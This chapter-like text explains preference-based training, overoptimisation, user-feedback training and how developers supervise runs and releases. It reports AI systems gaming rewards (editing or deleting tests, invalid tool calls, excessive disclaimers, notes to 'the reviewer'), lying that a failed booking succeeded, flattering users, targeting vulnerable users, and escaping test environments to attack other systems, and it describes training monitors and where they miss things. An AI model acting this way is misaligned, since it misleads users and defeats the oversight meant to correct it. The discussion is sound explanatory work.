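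Reinforcement learning from human comparisons became practical for large neural networks before anyone used it on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents that couldn't see the real score to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips, taking three to five seconds to choose from each pair.

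On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents made progress in most of them, but the Q*bert agent never learned to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between games may be luck.

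Some tests had no true reward to match. In one, Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing would cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon save little money.

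The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, and nobody was comparing the agent's new behaviour with better play.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general requests in 2022, using the demonstrations and rankings described earlier. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. On tasks where the answer had to stick to information in the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information,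 compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT didn't do significantly better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

Labellers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model hadn't just learned its trainers' personal tastes. But both groups came from the same vendors, and Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

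### Why a few thousand judgments go so far

Around 33,000 rankings influenced every answer that InstructGPT gave. This was possible because the model had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining. A pretrained model can produce polite or rude text, and careful or sloppy code. Rafailov and colleagues describe the remaining task as selecting the desired behaviour from this wide range of abilities. Selecting a behaviour takes much less information than teaching it from scratch.

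The reward model can then score millions of answers that annotators never saw, because each score takes little computing. The language model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on questions about carpets affects its answers about sofas, and perhaps about tax returns. Ouyang and colleagues saw some evidence of this in InstructGPT, which followed instructions about code and in languages other than English even though such instructions were rare in its fine-tuning data.

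Mistakes spread in the same way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a 2026 paper on overoptimisation, describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Perhaps the better answer in many training pairs admitted an error. The model scored apologies highly even when there was nothing to apologise for, which no annotator had asked it to do.

Training can also turn a mild preference among annotators into a strong one in the model. Suppose two answers are equally good, the starting model is equally likely to write either, and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the longer answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. By the formula from the DPO derivation, if β is 1, the best possible model would write the longer answer 60% of the time, as often as annotators chose it. If β is 0.1, it would write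 the longer answer about 58 times for every time it wrote the shorter one. A real training run may stop well short of that ratio and still exaggerate the preference.

Collecting more labels reduces random mistakes, since errors in favour of one answer tend to cancel out errors in favour of the other. It doesn't correct mistakes that most annotators share. If most of them mistakenly favour long answers, for example, more labels only reinforce the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher.

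### Training too hard against an imperfect score

If training continues for long enough, the score may keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of a model's answers at many points during training, and paying people for that many judgments would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used another model's judgments instead.

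"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the judgments of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. Some experiments used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

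The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score well:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Both a and b are fitted to the experiment. Roughly, a describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000, which makes it less likely that the curve fit only by chance.

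Optimizing against bigger proxies led to higher gold scores. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many distinct comparisons made a substantial difference, but repeating the same ones four times did not. The KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and didn't raise the best gold score the model could reach, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

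They attribute the fall to training that takes the model outside the range of answers the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the proxy would learn to reward length, and the model would write longer and longer answers until the extra text stopped helping or made them worse. In other experiments, they had seen models write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Simple random noise in the scores couldn't explain the fall, because in their analysis it slows the rise in the gold score but doesn't reverse it.

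The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model isn't a person. Even a proxy that matched it perfectly would reflect any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to *look* as though it was grasping a ball. The labels were wrong in that case, so a reward model that predicted them more accurately would have rewarded the trick more reliably.

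### More recent tests

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to measure how much extra labels help. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each could reach. This score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the score slightly less than going from 1,000 to 10,000, and it requires ten times as many additional comparisons.

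The pattern remained when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, though the formula fitted slightly less well. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Like the original experiment, theirs used no human preferences. They also only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had written, so they haven't shown that the formula holds when training changes the model's weights.

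Other recent runs show the same problem with different kinds of score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions, with its answers scored against written criteria. An independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the score used for training climbed to 72%. A similar run on science questions lost 22 points from its peak.

The gold score doesn't always rise before it falls. In *Better Call Reward*, a 2026 study of legal reasoning, the training score improved between steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 examples and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had become longer and included more citations, so they probably looked more like a lawyer's work.

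*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, another 2026 paper, explains why an imperfect score can produce several different curves, including steady improvement. If a score is exactly 5 points too high for every answer, it still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting the highest one does no harm. Errors that favour a particular kind of answer are dangerous because training will produce more of that kind.

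The standard remedy is to pause training, have people compare the model's latest answers, and train a new reward model on those comparisons. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k such rounds adds b × d × ln(k) to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Developers still rarely stop after a single pass of RLHF in production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, which says they keep updating the preference data, test prompts and reward models.

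### Where people come in now

As of 2026, much of the reinforcement learning in post-training (the stages after pretraining) no longer needs a reward model. If a question has a known answer, or the output can be tested, a program can compute the score. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses it to train a model that reads a coding agent's trajectory and predicts whether the resulting code passes its tests. The model receives +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The objective is the same as in RLHF, including the KL penalty, but this two-line rule replaces the reward model. More than 90% of the training data needed only test results, with no written reasoning to imitate.

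Such scores cost almost nothing to produce and come out the same every time, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, argues that they are harder to exploit than a learned reward. It advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever possible. This gives people a good deal of influence before training starts, because they decide which tasks to turn into exercises. It also biases training towards work that a program can mark, so a developer who follows the advice will have many exercises in algebra but relatively few in comforting a grieving customer.

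People also decide what counts as success. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a program that can check an answer doesn't determine what to reward or by how much. For example, developers have to decide whether a correct solution of forty lines should earn as much as one of ten. They may also want to reward style or consistency, and no answer key specifies how much weight to give it.

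Then somebody has to write the tests, or at least make sure they test the right thing. A test is a human judgment made in advance, and a model can exploit its gaps as it exploits a reward model's. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a scientific agent model, lists leaked solutions and manipulated tests (like the failing test that the coding assistant deleted) among the problems of training agents in environments where they can run code. The model's developers responded by making the verifier harder to exploit.

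When no program can grade the work, people still supply preferences, including for agents. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, a 2026 study, examines how an agent should respond after it has caused damage on someone's computer. Several repairs may be reasonable, and the top priority, such as speed or leaving other files alone, depends on the situation. The researchers had people compare recovery plans, trained a reward model on their choices, and used it to pick the best of several plans when the agent needed one. The comparisons guide the agent without changing its weights.

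Comparison is also still a common way to evaluate writing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, compares the model with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese functional writing and counts wins and ties. DeepSeek's model won 350 of the 527 comparisons in the reports category.

Training a model to produce expert writing is harder, because ordinary annotators may not recognise it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that preferences from non-experts can't certify expert quality. Instead of hiring new experts, its method uses judgments that experts have already made. It trains a reward to score published papers, prize-winning fiction and peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles above the output of current models. Reviewers and prize juries take the place of annotators, though they were judging human work for other purposes. The method saves a great deal of expert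 time, but it rewards resemblance to work that experts have accepted before and provides no way to get their judgment on an answer unlike anything they have read.

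## What happens when users' reactions become the feedback?

Annotators judge answers to questions that someone else asked. The user who asked usually knows better what she wanted, and she reacts to the answer without being paid. A developer who deletes half the code an assistant has just written is judging it, though she may not think of it that way. A company that trains on such reactions gets far more judgments than it could buy, but it can't choose who gives them.

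### What a live product records

Some feedback is explicit, meaning that users give it on purpose, such as by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down under a reply or adding a heart. Sometimes a chatbot shows two replies and the user picks the better one, which is the same preference comparison that annotators make.

Implicit feedback is what a company can infer from users' ordinary behavior. In a code editor, the signals include whether a user accepts a suggestion and whether the accepted code is still there a week later. In a chat, a user might press retry, rephrase the question, leave, or come back the next day. These signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. Someone who closes the window after one answer may have got what they needed or given up, and accepted code may remain because it is good or because nobody has looked at it since.

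In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. People gave feedback by rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake (with or without the correction), asking for something the answer had left out, or praising the answer. More than half of the labelled messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to label more conversations, but when checked against their own labels, it chose the right category only 49% of the time.

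Praise was also a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random requests, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. A company that rewarded every praised answer would partly be training its model to answer such requests.

### Who clicks and who stays silent

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot get a heart. The hearts are concentrated in chats where people are bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and users often add one as a friendly way to end the conversation.

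Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that people rate an answer when it delights them or, far more often, when something has gone wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a day and satisfies the user in 8,000 of them:

| | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who click | 1% | 10% |
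| Clicks | 80 thumbs up | 200 thumbs down |

Only 29% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of users were satisfied. The company could still use the ratings to compare two versions if the same distortion affected both, but a new version can change who clicks. Suppose the new version satisfies only 7,000 users, but its tone is so warm that 4% of them click thumbs up. The company then gets 280 thumbs up, along with 300 thumbs down from 10% of the other 3,000 users. The approval rating has risen from 29% to 48%, even though the share of satisfied users has fallen from 80% to 70%.

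If the company knew how often each group clicks, it could correct the distortion by dividing each group's clicks by its click rate (80 / 0.01 = 8,000 and 200 / 0.10 = 2,000). But the clicks alone don't reveal those rates. The same 80 and 200 would appear if both groups clicked 2.8% of the time and only about 2,860 users were satisfied. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore group conversations by topic and start from rough estimates of the response rates. In a test with simulated clicks, their method came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true figure, while the plain average was off by 25 to 43. Without those estimates, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points. They also cite a real product whose ratings suggested that 34% of answers were good, while the corrected figure was 83%. But that example comes from their own earlier filing, and the 83% is itself an estimate.

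### From clicks to weights

Thumbs and hearts are hard to use in RLHF, because the Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt and a user normally sees only one. Han and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict the chance that a response would get a heart. They used a million responses from live conversations and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough examples to learn from. They counted every response without a heart as a negative example, including responses to the many users who never send hearts.

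The team then trained a Llama model against this score, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on live users. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on hearts and by 28% with a weight three times as large. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Overoptimisation could also produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people tend to send a heart at the end of a chat.

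Meta's experiment worked in batches, in which the team collected reactions, trained on them and then released a new model. The company behind Cursor, a code editor, has cut this cycle to hours. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer's chance of accepting is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

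0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing it therefore pays only if she has more than a 25% chance of accepting it, and the model learns when to suggest nothing.

The training method makes the current version's successful actions more likely, so it needs reactions to that version. Cursor therefore had to release each new version and gather reactions to it before the next training step, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to ignore.

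Cursor has since applied a similar approach to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the new version before it goes live. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the post gives no margins of error.

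Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers fixed both problems by changing how they calculated the reward.

They argue that such tricks are harder for a model to pull off when its users need working code. This is plausible, but only if the reward captures what those users want. It didn't with the clarifying questions, and the engineers noticed the problem by monitoring Composer's behaviour.

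### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared the following week and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and is more detailed and more tentative about the cause.

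The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy". One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, likely amplified the shift. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

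Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an existing one. If the original score subtracts one point for flattery and the new score adds two, a flattering answer gains a point overall. But neither of OpenAI's accounts reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared prompts instead of live users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, whose job includes chatting with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release process also had no test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update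 with good results because a few people were uneasy about it. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. According to OpenAI, such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If training has made a model better at getting thumbs up, it should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

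OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday. It monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation, because this was quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions helped expose the problem, although they had also helped the update get released. Perhaps people enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after several replies. In its first account, OpenAI said it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

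OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy checks to its release tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Using long-term satisfaction this way is difficult because people may also keep coming back to a chatbot that flatters them.

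### What people approve of

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some talked to a version that affirmed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do. They were about 25% more convinced that they were right than people who talked to a less flattering version, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In the study's 2025 preprint, this group rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher.

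The participants were all in the United States, and they reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did. If their intentions do predict their behavior, a company that replaced thumbs with return visits would still reward flattery. Approval and return visits were also related in Meta's data, where Han and colleagues found that new users who sent more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

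Real ratings show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a model to classify over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for chats that could give the user false beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Users gave these chats a thumbs up more often than average.

Approval was well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its moral judgments, often with signs of regret. But approval was above average when a user had come to believe something false, presumably because users didn't know the belief was false and can't report harm they haven't noticed.

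The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful answers. Serious cases were also rare. In a separate sample of ordinary chats, fewer than one in 1,000 had the potential for severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe problem. Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made little difference to the share that were disempowering. A good reward model may therefore reduce the bias in users' raw ratings, but this one didn't reverse it.

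*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what might happen if developers trained directly on users' approval, with language models playing the users. In one exercise, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The trained model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because admitting the error got bad ratings.

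In another experiment, the model acted as a therapist. Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise that 2% from their background details and to encourage such habits only in them. It learned this without being told to target anyone, because treating the two groups differently earned the most reward.

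Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect this, since the model behaved well with almost everyone. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, didn't help much. The researchers also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began talking users out of their trips instead. The experiment used small models and simulated users, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real products. But it does make good averages less reassuring, because a model can score well on average while treating 2% of people badly.

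### What only the user knows

Companies would still lose a lot of information by ignoring their users. A programmer knows what her code is meant to do and soon finds out whether it works. Cursor's engineers point out that her computer is much easier to simulate than she is. Users also find faults quickly, including some that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's offline tests missed a fault that became clear within three days of the GPT-4o release.

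Complaints seem especially useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers that real users had complained about, either with the complaint or without it. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without. For a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

Another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24). The researchers also planted errors in good answers, such as changing a command that deleted inactive accounts so that it deleted every account. Agreement was much stronger on these (a kappa of 0.81), and feedback still raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

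Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a model judge to choose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint. They looked at real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. The judge preferred this revision 34% of the time when the large model had written both, and 54% of the time when the smaller one had. A company that relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that user feedback was useless.

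This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found user feedback disappointing. They compared answers written in response to a complaint with fresh answers from the same model. A reward model preferred the answers written after a complaint only 19% of the time when it wasn't shown the complaint, but 48% of the time when it was. Even 48% is no better than a tie, and training on the improved answers helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. So how researchers evaluate feedback accounts for some of the poor results, though probably not all.

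Many complaints also apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the request is fair, but it would be a mistake to make every later recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified about 48% of the complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Unlike a thumbs up, a specific complaint at least gives a developer something to check against the answer.

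### Consent and privacy

To learn from a reaction, a company needs the conversation that led to it. Meta's reward model used up to ten turns of history for each message, so someone who sends a heart at the end of a long chat may also be sharing what she wrote about her divorce several messages earlier. Giving feedback can also affect how long a company keeps the conversation. Anthropic keeps rated chats longer than ordinary ones, which is why Sharma and colleagues used rated chats to study changes over a year.

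Consent is less clear for implicit feedback, since a person who rephrases a question hasn't decided to rate anything. WildChat, one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues studied, explicitly offered users free access to GPT models in return for their conversation logs. But a user can agree only for herself, not for other people she mentions, such as a sister whose illness she asks for advice about.

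Researchers can study conversations without reading them. Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio to summarize groups of similar chats. This protects users' privacy but is less useful for training, which usually requires the original text. Asking users for permission first is fairer, but it adds another selection effect because the people who agree may want different things from those who refuse.

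Withdrawing consent later is harder still. Deleting a stored conversation doesn't undo the changes that training on it has already made to a model's weights. If a company releases a new version every five hours, two or three versions could already reflect a programmer's conversation by the time she changes her mind the next morning.

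## How do people supervise a training run and decide on release?

Cursor's engineers caught Composer avoiding bad scores because they watched its behavior as well as its scores. Developers of larger models need people to do the same, but a reinforcement learning run can last for weeks and produce far more trajectories than anyone could read. During the run, staff are on the loop, which means they monitor training and can intervene. The release has a human in the loop because a person must approve it.

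### What staff can see during a run

The reward curve, which shows the average score of the model's recent attempts, is the easiest thing to watch. At intervals the computer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and engineers test it on questions the model hasn't trained on. They can also read individual trajectories.

Suppose a company trains a coding model with a grader that runs some tests and gives one point if they all pass. In the first week, 40% of the model's attempts earn the point, and by the third week 70% do. The model may now solve 70% of the tasks, or it may solve 35% and earn the point on another 35% by editing the tests so that they always pass. The reward curve is the same in both cases. Testing checkpoints on new problems may help, because the score of a model that edits tests would have fallen from 40% to 35%. But if the new problems use the same kind of grader,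 the model can edit those tests too.

If half of the successful attempts are fake because the model edited the tests, an engineer who reads five at random has a 97% chance of seeing at least one fake. Rare tricks are much harder to find this way. If the model cheats once in 1,000 attempts, the engineer would have to read about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, while Claude Mythos Preview was in training, staff noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The habit had spread from tasks that did mention one. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, which presumably raised its score. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint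 from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks.

Going back takes time, but if developers instead drop each bad trajectory that a monitor catches and carry on, the model still learns from the ones the monitor missed. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked OpenAI about this risk in an exchange that the blogger thezvi quoted, and OpenAI's Micah Carroll replied that many details still needed "ironing out". Anthropic says it modified its newer training monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor.

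Automated monitors now do most of the reviewing during a training run. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger models, which examine the monitored model's actions and reasoning. If the larger models find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

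### Checking the tasks before training

Finding a faulty task before training is easier than undoing what a model has learned from it. Each of an agent's training tasks comes with an environment, which includes the files and tools the agent can use and the grader that scores its work. A reviewer can test the grader by submitting a correct solution, a wrong one and an empty one, and checking that only the correct one passes. She also has to check that the task can be solved honestly, because otherwise the model can only earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic has found that environments contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour when the grader can be cheated or the task has no honest solution.

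The company didn't notice Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency towards reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task) until late in training, and has been building tools to detect such problems since then. By spring 2026, an automated system was reviewing every environment before and during training. But a person had to rule on each flag, and new environments were arriving faster than the system could vet them. Staff also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

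In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and had the people responsible for each environment test and repair it. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, and each repaired one needed a new certificate before another run could use it. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic does not report how often this happened, but says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

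To find out how much these faults matter, the company trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could have exploited. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment concentrated the faulty tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm they would do if they made up a tenth of a normal training mixture.

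### Blocking dangerous actions by hand

An older method was to have a person stop each dangerous action while an agent was still learning. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person spent four hours overseeing an agent as it played Atari games, and blocked any move that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. A second model learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over the blocking. This prevented all of the simple catastrophes but only some of the more complex ones, and the agent found situations in which the second model failed.

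The researchers concluded that their method wouldn't scale to harder environments because it would take too much human labour. Rare dangers require even more labour, since the second model needs examples to learn from. If an agent comes close to a catastrophe once in 10,000 actions, a person has to watch about a million actions to collect 100 examples. At one second each, that takes roughly 35 eight-hour days. Anthropic's current monitor for evaluations blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the person sees only the flagged cases.

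### Comparing checkpoints blind

A training run can produce several usable checkpoints, and somebody has to choose between them. When no program can grade the work, developers can give two checkpoints the same prompts and ask people which answers they prefer. The comparison should be blind, meaning that the judges don't know which checkpoint produced which answer, because someone who expects the newer model to be better may find reasons to prefer it. The software should also vary which answer comes first, in case people favour the one they read first.

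Suppose the new checkpoint wins 54% of 500 comparisons. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 500), or about 4.4 percentage points. The interval runs from 49.6% to 58.4%, which includes 50%, so the result is only weak evidence of an improvement and doesn't establish one. The same win rate over 2,000 comparisons would give an interval of 51.8% to 56.2%. DeepSeek's 350 wins in 527 comparisons with Gemini, mentioned earlier, give an interval of about 62% to 70%, clearly above half.

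The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Five judges provide less information if they read the same pair of answers than if they read different pairs. Testing many checkpoints also creates false winners. If a team compares 20 new checkpoints with the old one and none is really better, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better, assuming separate comparisons for each. The team can guard against this by testing the apparent winner again on new prompts. Blinding doesn't remove tastes that the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers, so a checkpoint can still win by writing more.

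### Expert testing and the decision to release

Comparisons like these measure how good ordinary answers are. Expert testers look for the worst thing a model can do, which sometimes takes a long time to find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent. The specialists used it to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after its release. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to make an attack that worked about half the time. Early access had helped the specialists, but customers were already using the product when they found the flaws.

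The experts' findings helped determine which of OpenAI's rules applied to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from more recent flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level of cyber capability that requires safeguards during development as well as before release under its rules.

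Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Executives can therefore go ahead despite other people's doubts, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's system card for Astra also lists an earlier check, a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must go through before employees can use it.

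OpenAI released Astra but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities. Part of the evidence for its safety came from tests in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

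### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause, it isolated its research systems more strictly and extended monitoring, which hadn't covered every run that used tools.

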